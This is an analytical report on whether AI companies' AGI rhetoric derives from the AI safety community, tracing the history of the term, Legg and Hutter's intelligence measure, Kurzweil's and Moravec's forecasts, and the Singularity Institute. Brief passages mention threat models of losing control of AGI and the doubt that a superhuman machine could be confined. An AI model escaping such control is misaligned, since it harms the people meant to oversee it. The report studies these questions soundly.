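# Do AI companies talk about AGI because of the AI safety community?

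## The question and why it matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and there is no generally accepted test for it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, are all trying to build AGI, under that name or another. This report uses "the AGI narrative" to mean the public claim, which their leaders make to investors and governments, that AGI is achievable, near and of decisive importance.

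A smaller group, the AI safety community, made much the same claim earlier and added a warning. Its members are people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. Its first organisation was the Singularity Institute, which the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and forums such as LessWrong came later. Some members went on to advise, finance or work for the companies, so the companies may partly be repeating the community's own message about AGI, with more money behind it. This possibility bears on an old dispute among the advocates over whether speaking up does more harm than good.

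### How a warning can feed a race

The harm they have in mind is a race between states to build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers in such a race: a rival may get there first, the competition may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI because the racers skimp on safety. In the paper's account, states would race because they believe whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. An advocate who wants a minister to take the dangers seriously has to explain that AI may become that powerful, but the minister may remember only how powerful it could be.

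The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called the general problem an attention hazard, which exists when merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even if the idea is already "known". Someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, and a public debate about the worst vulnerabilities shortens the search. The fact that an idea is already in print is therefore a poor defence for drawing attention to it. But onlookers also learn from a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's examples mostly involve enemies who intend harm, which a government interested in AGI need not, but the same mechanism applies to any powerful actor with more options than it can attend to.

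In a 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described how warning someone about AI can lead them to want it built. An advocate tries to persuade a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The advocate has to explain the power first, and it is easier to grasp than the danger, so the friend absorbs only that part and tries to make sure the right people build AI before the wrong ones do. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen several times, but he gave no examples, so his report is hard to weigh. He worried most about national-security officials, because he thought they were prone to conclude that if AI is dangerous, their own country should build it first.

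The worry influenced practical advice. *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a strategy guide for people working on AI policy, lists "Avoid publicizing AGI risk" among its more promising options, with 60% beside it. But Karnofsky thought that without the advocates, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been aware of the risks. On balance, that seemed worse to him.

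### The counterfactual argument

Others have a quicker answer: states would have noticed AGI anyway. The expectation is at least as old as 2013, when *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on how the powerful would handle AI, quoted a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano. In it the approach of AGI becomes fairly clear some time ahead, "perhaps years", and governments grow concerned. The rise of the companies has given the argument a more concrete form:

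1. Advocacy creates an attention hazard only so far as it makes states and investors notice AGI when they would have missed it, or notice it sooner, or take it more seriously.
2. AI companies tell states and investors that AGI is near and decisive.
3. States and investors listen to the companies.
4. The companies would say this without the advocates.
5. So states and investors would have noticed AGI at about the same time, and taken it about as seriously, without the advocates.
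6. So advocacy adds little attention hazard.

Premise 2 is well supported, at least for the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Premise 3 is a little less certain. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, so someone had persuaded it that AGI was important. But officials may also discount what companies say as sales talk and put more trust in scientists with nothing to sell. In that case, advocates add credibility that the companies cannot, and the attention hazard is larger than the argument implies.

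Premise 4 often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it. If the companies took their message from the advocates, then that message was one of the ways advocacy reached Washington, and it can't be cited as proof that Washington would have heard the same thing without the advocates. Premise 4 can also be partly false. Without the advocates, the companies might have said the same thing some years later, or talked about productivity and automation without mentioning the fate of the world.

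How much premise 4 has to cover depends on the decision. Judging what advocacy did in 2005 or 2015 requires the premise to hold for that whole history. Somebody deciding this week whether to brief a senator needs to know only that the companies will keep talking whatever she does. Her decision still matters, because at least one major power, China, may not have decided whether to race. Donald Trump already seems convinced that AI is a race, and Rendall and colleagues quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think it may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold.

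### Descent, motive and present dependence

People who argue about premise 4 tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether the companies got the idea of AGI from the safety community. The second is whether the companies now have their own reasons to repeat it, such as raising money, hiring researchers or fending off regulation. The third is whether the AGI narrative would weaken if the advocates stopped, or did less, from now on.

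Mother's Day in the United States shows how much the answers can differ. The holiday began with Anna Jarvis, who organised the first celebrations in 1908 and lobbied until President Wilson proclaimed it in 1914. Florists, card makers and restaurants soon had their own reasons to promote it. Jarvis came to hate what they had made of it and spent much of her later life trying, without success, to get it abolished. By descent, the holiday depends entirely on Jarvis, but its present marginal dependence on her had fallen to nothing by the time it survived her opposition.

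Evidence on one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence on another. A founder's reading list is evidence of where the idea came from, and a company's fundraising is evidence of its motive, but neither settles what would happen if the advocates stopped talking about AGI. Talking about AGI might serve a company's commercial interests only because advocates keep the audience receptive. For example, an investor is easier to persuade after hearing from independent scientists that AGI is plausible. But a founder who got the idea from LessWrong fifteen years ago may by now believe it so firmly that nothing posted there makes any difference.

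Historical dependence is how far today's AGI narratives would be missing, later or different if the safety community had never existed. Tracing the descent of those narratives does not answer this question. There are two common mistakes in trying to answer it from the evidence.

Company leaders and safety advocates both talk about machines that improve themselves and leave people behind. They could both have taken this idea from science fiction or from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described such an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, so the similarity does not show that one group got it from the other. Showing influence would take more specific evidence, such as a letter, a borrowed phrase or a founder's own recollection. The question also matters to the companies' audience. A minister who hears from a safety institute and a chief executive that AGI is near has heard two independent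 opinions only if neither got the view from the other and they did not both get it from the same source.

An outcome is overdetermined when it had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. If a pipe bursts in a cellar on the night a river floods it, the pipe does let water in, but the cellar would have been wet anyway. Similarly, the safety community could have given the companies their message even if the companies would have come to it on their own. Often the other cause would have acted later, so the actual cause made the outcome happen sooner. Estimates of how many years the community brought AGI forward differ widely because they depend on how soon somebody else would have tried to build it.

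It is much easier to claim that something would have happened anyway than to show it, because the backup cause never took effect. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, supposes that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch with the thought that someone else would do it otherwise. But the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also professed to care about safety and justified their own work in the same way. Each group may have been replaceable, but without the community they all came from, the replacements would not have been there either.

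### Who counts as the safety community

The answer depends on who counts as part of the AI safety community, and writers define it very differently. The philosopher Émile Torres defines it broadly in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres includes Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those with "doomer" concerns, because all four have said that AI could destroy humanity.

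Musk is a good test of where to draw the safety community's boundary. He co-founded OpenAI, and in early 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. If Musk belongs to the community, then OpenAI and xAI are partly its own work. If he doesn't, OpenAI looks like something the advocates may have helped to talk a rich outsider into, which is close to a textbook attention hazard, and xAI looks more like ordinary rivalry. On the wide definition, imagining history without the community means removing Musk himself, along with his fortune and his taste for enormous projects, so historical dependence becomes nearly true by definition. On the narrow definition, it means removing only some of what he read and some of the people he talked to.

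It is also unclear whether Anthropic's staff count as part of the safety community. Many early employees came from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with one's money and career, which overlaps heavily with that community. Karnofsky, who had warned of the friend who runs off to build AI first, has since joined the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If such people still count as members, asking whether the AGI narrative would fade without the community is partly circular, because removing the community would also remove some of Anthropic's own staff. If they stop counting once hired, the community shrinks every time a company recruits from it. Their own explanations don't settle whether they belong. According to *What just happened?*, people at Anthropic sometimes justify their work as alignment research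 (research on making AI do what people intend) and sometimes by the need to beat OpenAI or China. The essay concludes that the term "AI safety" is now mainly useful for describing a social cluster.

A narrow definition of the AI safety community, limited to people whose main concern is catastrophe from AI, suits the question better. When we ask where companies' talk of AGI came from, we classify people who joined a company by what they did beforehand. When we ask why companies talk about AGI today, we classify them by their employer. Under this definition, Musk is an outsider whom the community influenced. Anthropic's founders brought the community's ideas into a company, but the company's statements today need explaining like any other company's. The definition isn't neutral, because it makes it somewhat easier to conclude that companies talk about AGI independently of the community.

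### Two starting positions

Torres holds that the AI safety community created the AGI race and has done more than any other group to accelerate it. In Torres's account, its members founded some of the companies, gave others early funding, wrote the books and blog posts that made AGI a respectable ambition, and held the conferences where its builders met. In a 2023 post quoted by Salon, Altman similarly credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres concedes that Altman was partly trolling but thinks he was right, and finds it plausible that there would be no AGI race today without the doomers.

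That last step needs more than a list of contributions, because the race might have happened without them. When large language models had only recently become fashionable, a contributor to the discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argued that believers still drove most of the progress towards AGI, rather than money or geopolitics, and that no major organisation outside the three companies had a solid plan for reaching it. On this view, if the three had closed, the vision might have faded, as a good start-up idea can when nobody picks it up.

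The opposing position is that a race was coming anyway. On this view, computing power was getting cheaper regardless of what anyone wrote about extinction, and capable AI is worth a lot of money. Sooner or later somebody would have built very large models, seen them work and told investors about their potential, and governments would have followed. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* applies this argument to a real decision. Its author used to oppose openness about AGI for fear of starting a race, but reports a change of mind because "to a significant extent this race is happening anyway". That claim is about the present, so it is compatible with Torres's account of how the race began.

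The history of the atomic bomb supports the inevitability view less than one might expect, because it suggests that a state can know a weapon is possible and still not race to build it. The physicist Leo Szilard helped alert the American government to the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, and later petitioned against using it on Japan. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States probably would not have rushed to build the bomb outside the Second World War, when spending 0.4% of GDP on it would have been harder to justify. It adds that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only through immense espionage.

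The two sides also sometimes mean different races. Torres means the one between companies, while Rendall and colleagues fear one between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the American race with China began as a fiction promoted by people who stood to gain from it, and that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. If so, both sides could be partly right. The safety community might have helped start the race between companies, and the companies might then have had good reason to invent the one between states. The clearest point in favour of the inevitability side is that researchers were trying to build machines that think like people decades before anyone founded an institute to study the risks.

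## The term "artificial general intelligence" and its first researchers

### The aim before the name

The founders of AI research wanted to build machines with the full range of human intelligence. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a proposal dated 31 August 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. He and his co-authors conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the first generation of researchers expected to succeed within a few decades. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

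In the same year I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had been giving talks on the subject since October 1962, according to a note in the paper (reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the process could then slow down or stall. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

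Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It also includes a warning: the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits that condition, while the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge keeps it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Both people excited about such machines and people worried about them could therefore have started from Good's paper, 35 years before the Singularity Institute existed.

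The early optimism faded as programs that handled toy problems failed on ordinary ones. Funders lost patience, and most researchers turned to specific tasks. The best-known result was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* now describes it as superhuman only in a narrow sense. McCarthy and a few other eminent researchers kept writing about human-level AI, but they were a small minority in the field.

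### Who coined the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" also dates from 1997, in Mark Gubrud's paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, presented it at a conference of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. The paper defines advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of people in essentially any industrial or military operation, whether or not they are conscious. This is close to the current meaning, with more emphasis on factories and armies.

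*Nanotechnology and International Security* is mostly about machines that could build weapons and copies of themselves molecule by molecule, but Gubrud argued that AI alone could lead to much the same dangers. People limited the pace of arms production during the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A state that could replace them with AI could order a huge build-up at once. Its rivals, afraid of falling behind, would feel pressure to start first. Gubrud cited Vinge's 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, and thought such a transition would be even more frightening if the machines were divided between hostile states.

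The first known mention of AGI was in a warning about an arms race, three years before the Singularity Institute was founded. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed it, and the term had to be invented again. This suggests that warning about a dangerous technology doesn't reliably draw powerful people's attention to it.

The second invention of the term came from the circle around Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics. In the late 1990s Goertzel ran a New York company called Intelligenesis, later Webmind, which tried to build a thinking machine and also worked on commercial software. Its staff included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Pei Wang, who had his own approach to general AI. Cassio Pennachin led its research and development from 1998 until 2001, when the company collapsed. Webmind was small, but it shows that a business could pursue general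 AI before there was an organised safety community to get the idea from.

Around 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were editing a book about such projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel explained in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that this title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but the obvious alternative, "strong AI", already meant something else in philosophy: the claim that machines can really have minds. "General intelligence" also had a useful association with the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure.

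Accounts differ slightly on who suggested the term. Goertzel named Legg alone in 2011 and again in 2013. In a later podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he thought it was either Legg or Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who contributed to the book, and guessed that both believe they invented it. Voss said on an Intel podcast that he, Legg and Goertzel decided on the title together, which is compatible with Legg having proposed it. Legg is the most likely source because Goertzel's two earlier accounts are closer to the event, though both rely on his memory alone.

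Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book was published, and has joked that some Russian will turn out to have published the term in 1953. Two people came up with the term independently, which suggests that someone would have found a similar name fairly soon anyway.

### A small field with little money

Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* took several years to appear. Goertzel dates it to 2005, and other writers often give 2007. By then he had begun to organise a field around its title. He described how in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute.

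Goertzel said openly that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's work. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, to help him raise funds. Klein had little success with investors and concluded that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. In 2006 they held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which was free so that the right people would come. They paid for it themselves, with Klein covering most of the cost. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event. Goertzel and Klein were therefore already using publicity about AGI to raise money in 2005, on a very small scale and without much success.

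Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" and kept quiet to protect their reputations. Legg remembered the same stigma, telling the journalist Cade Metz that around 2007 anyone who talked about general AI was thought "at best eccentric" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI*, 2024). If Goertzel is right about the secret enthusiasts, some researchers still held the ambition of the 1950s and needed only some respectability to discuss it openly. He is not a neutral witness, since this account makes his conferences look well timed. But he conceded that nobody can tell how much the conferences achieved, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without them.

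### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

AGI was a technical research programme as well as a name. Its most ambitious theory came from Legg and Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and reduced them to one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into an equation:

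$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent is anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far, whether a program or a person.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing.
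- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sum runs over all of them.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for more.

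Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

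Suppose there were only two environments: a game in which the agent chooses between two buttons and the same one always gives a reward, and chess. Let the button game have a complexity of 3 bits and chess 10 bits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. These numbers are invented, and the real complexity of chess is far higher. A chess program that gets a reward of 0.9 at chess and nothing from the buttons has an intelligence of 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded gets 0.8 from the buttons and nothing at chess, so its intelligence is 0.8/8, or 0.1. By this measure, the learner is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the chess program. Legg and Hutter reached the same ranking when they compared Deep Blue with a learner of this kind.

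The result depends heavily on the weights. If the two environments counted equally, the chess program would win by 0.45 to 0.4. In the full sum, the learner also gains from many other environments, but their value depends on the weights too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to making decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights.

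As Legg and Hutter acknowledged, the equation defines intelligence but does not provide a usable test of it, because no computer can calculate $K$ in general. The ranking of agents can also change depending on which reference computer runs the programs. In theory a perfect agent exists, which Hutter had named AIXI, but no real machine could run it.

Some researchers thought the equation was obviously right and already well known, while others dismissed it but couldn't explain what was wrong with it. One of the two authors chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation.

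The theory drew mainly on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, and on the prediction work of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop. A grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation supported the 2007 paper. This line of research therefore runs from the 1950s to Legg, a future founder of DeepMind, without depending on the safety community, though Legg did have ties to it.

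### How separate was the field from the safety community?

Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, and the talk influenced him. His doctoral thesis won a $10,000 "Singularity Prize", as Hutter recorded in the references to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate provided the money. But the prize rewarded work he had already done, and academics examined the thesis in June 2008, according to the university's notice of the event, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008).

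The two groups overlapped in other ways. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, and by 2013 Goertzel was an adviser to MIRI. Goertzel found some of the other contributors, including Voss, through what he called the "transhumanist and singularitarian world" of people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology or expected machines to surpass humans soon. Much of the overlap came from that older, wider circle, which also included the Singularity Institute.

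People in the same circle disagreed about the danger. In 2010 Goertzel published a blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which rejected the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He was more diplomatic with Muehlhauser three years later. He supported efforts to keep the world acceptable by human standards as AI advanced, but thought MIRI framed the problem too narrowly by concentrating on the first self-improving machine. He also doubted that workshops between MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford would do much to build a wider research community. In 2023, according to the biographical article *Ben Goertzel*, he opposed efforts to curb AI research and predicted that AGI would be good for humanity on balance.

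The safety community, narrowly defined, did not create the field of AGI research. Webmind and Gubrud's paper came before the Singularity Institute, Hutter's theory had its own sources, and the man who did most to spread the term rejected the community's central argument. It is less clear whether the field could have produced a large company by itself. Its leading organisers had struggled to fund a free workshop, and pursuing AGI could still damage a researcher's reputation. When Muehlhauser asked how MIRI might build its own field, Goertzel suggested, among other things, finding someone to write a counterpart to *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, which had reached far more people than any AGI conference.

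## Kurzweil and Silicon Valley's belief in a singularity

*The Singularity Is Near* gave dates for when machines would match and then surpass people. Kurzweil based them mainly on the falling price of computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been using this method since the 1970s, and Vinge relied on it in 1993. Neither could have learned it from the safety community, which did not yet exist.

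### Dating the singularity by the price of computers

As a student in the early 1970s, Moravec found that his mainframe was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought faster machines were essential, so he tried to estimate how much computing a brain does and when anyone could buy that much. His answer kept changing, as Moravec recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

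| Date of estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A computer costing 10,000 dollars | 2020 or 2030 |
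| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A personal computer costing 1,000 dollars | About 2030 |

His predicted date moved later partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, and partly because he gave up hoping that anyone would pay for a huge machine. By his reasoning, a funder willing to spend billions could have had the hardware decades before ordinary buyers could get it.

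Moravec explained the last estimate in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). He started with the retina because researchers know fairly well what it does. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take 100 trillion. This last step is weak because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume had given him a figure ten times lower.

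Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate and, without making such a calculation, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge thought that if they were right, the singularity might never happen.

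Kurzweil had more data. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, compared 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the speed that a thousand dollars would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He concluded that the exponential growth was itself accelerating. An appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a formula for the trend:

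$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(Y-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

Here $S$ is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys in year $Y$. The date for brain-level hardware follows in three steps:

1. Kurzweil estimated that a program reproducing what each region of the brain does would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. For the year 2000, the formula gives 10 to the power of 20.4 − 11, or 9.4. That is about 2.5 billion calculations per second.
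3. The brain needs about four million times as much, which is 22 doublings. At one doubling a year, the hardware would arrive in 2022. The formula gives 2023, because its doubling time is slightly more than a year in 2000 and shrinks after that.

Kurzweil expected AI itself to take a little longer. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil (not Dario Amodei's essay of the same title), quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He put the singularity at 2045.

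Mistakes about the brain affect this calculation less than mistakes about the trend in computing speed. Kurzweil thought that simulating every connection between neurons in more detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times as many, but on his curve that delays the date only to about 2031. If the speed had doubled every two years from 2000 instead of every year, a thousand dollars would not buy a brain's worth of computing until 2044.

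Kurzweil's theoretical argument for the trend is also weak. In the appendix, he assumes that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Exponential growth follows from these two assumptions. But the second implies that a computer twice as fast always yields twice as many discoveries a year. If each discovery is harder than the last, growth slows.

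The largest gap is between having the hardware and having a mind. Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that whether the software would exist was more controversial than whether the hardware would. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. The resulting machine exceeded the 10 trillion operations per second that Moravec had once thought enough for a brain, but nobody knew how to make it think.

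### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s, many people who took these forecasts seriously were Extropians, a mostly libertarian group who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other human limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the notable members of the group's email list. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* also links Moravec and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* to the movement, whose own magazine had several thousand subscribers. So some of the people who later warned about AI took part in the same discussions as the enthusiasts in the 1990s.

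On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, sent the list a plan for bringing about the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He already feared human extinction, but he thought the most likely cause was a war fought with nanotechnology. A superintelligent AI was supposed to prevent that, so he thought it was safest to build one quickly.

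The plan involved creating an AI industry. Volunteers would write free AI software that helped programmers find bugs and work faster, companies would adopt it to save money, and the prospect of profit would attract more developers. Yudkowsky hoped for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and no interference from politicians. He would have preferred that only people who liked technology heard about the singularity, but he doubted that this was possible. He had a feeling, for which he offered no evidence, that "if we don't spread it, someone else will". He used this early form of the counterfactual argument to justify spreading enthusiasm rather than warnings.

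Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, its goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a slightly different goal from the institute's tax filings, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards people. These goals were compatible because Yudkowsky at first treated friendliness as something to build in rather than as a reason to slow down.

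His view changed over the next few years. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design an AI with benevolent goals. Around then, the Singularity Institute was starting to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. But Yudkowsky recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he still thought of friendliness as a precaution, "just to be sure". He realised only later, while trying to write a science-fiction story, that a powerful AI would steer the world towards whatever goal its makers had given it, and that the design he had worked out in 1997 would have wiped out the human race.

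The Institute kept promoting AGI after it began to worry about it. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quoted its description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and in 2008 the Institute gave a grant to his OpenCog project, which was trying to build AGI with open-source software. So the safety community's first organisation was still funding AGI development eight years after it began.

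The advocates and the enthusiasts drew on the same sources: Kurzweil credited Good and Vinge in his 2001 essay, and Yudkowsky also cites Good. Vinge's 1993 paper already contained much of the later warning. He thought the human race might become extinct, doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined, and argued that banning such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. A chief executive who now says that AGI may be deadly but that competitors will build it anyway could have got both ideas from Vinge.

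How someone talks about AGI can sometimes show which source they used. Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. An executive who predicts AGI by extending a price curve sounds more like Kurzweil, and one who worries about the goals of a self-improving program sounds more like Yudkowsky. But many people heard both men, often at the same event.

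### The Singularity Summits, Google and Larry Page

That event was the Singularity Summit, which the Institute started with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first was at Stanford in May 2006, and later ones alternated between the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. The programme also covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, so people with no interest in AI safety could have reason to attend. In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded in 2008 to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. Timelines quotes one supporter who welcomed the sale because the Summit had always been off-topic for the Institute. But for seven years the safety community's main organisation had helped run the best-known gathering of singularity enthusiasts.

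Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in the same month. This doesn't prove that its executives believed his dates, because he was an accomplished inventor who had worked on text and speech recognition for decades, and Google wanted him to work on language. The evidence is better for Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* quotes his view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that people should let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Kurzweil had promised that civilisation would stay human because people would merge with their machines, but Page seems to have cared less about whether humans or machines ended up dominant.

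The quotation comes from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled a conversation in which Page argued passionately for this view. Page did not publish it himself. Tegmark co-founded an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Musk, who was also alarmed, described his own quarrel with Page. Both men had reason to remember Page at his most extreme, but their accounts broadly agree. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay that calls such opinions a niche position in the AI world, though one with influential supporters. People who hold these opinions want superhuman machines for their own sake, so they don't need warnings about the machines' power to become interested.

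### Believers with money

By 2005, Silicon Valley had rich people who were interested in superhuman AI. Google's IPO in 2004 had made Page a billionaire, and Thiel had made a fortune from PayPal. If belief and money were enough to produce AGI companies, someone should have started a well-funded one soon afterwards.

Very little money went to AGI. In the winter of 2005–06 Thiel matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to a total of $100,000. In 2008 a Google programme for student programmers supported 11 interns on OpenCog. Goertzel and Klein had little success with investors. It seems enthusiasts could spread the idea of AGI for years without anybody investing much money in building it.

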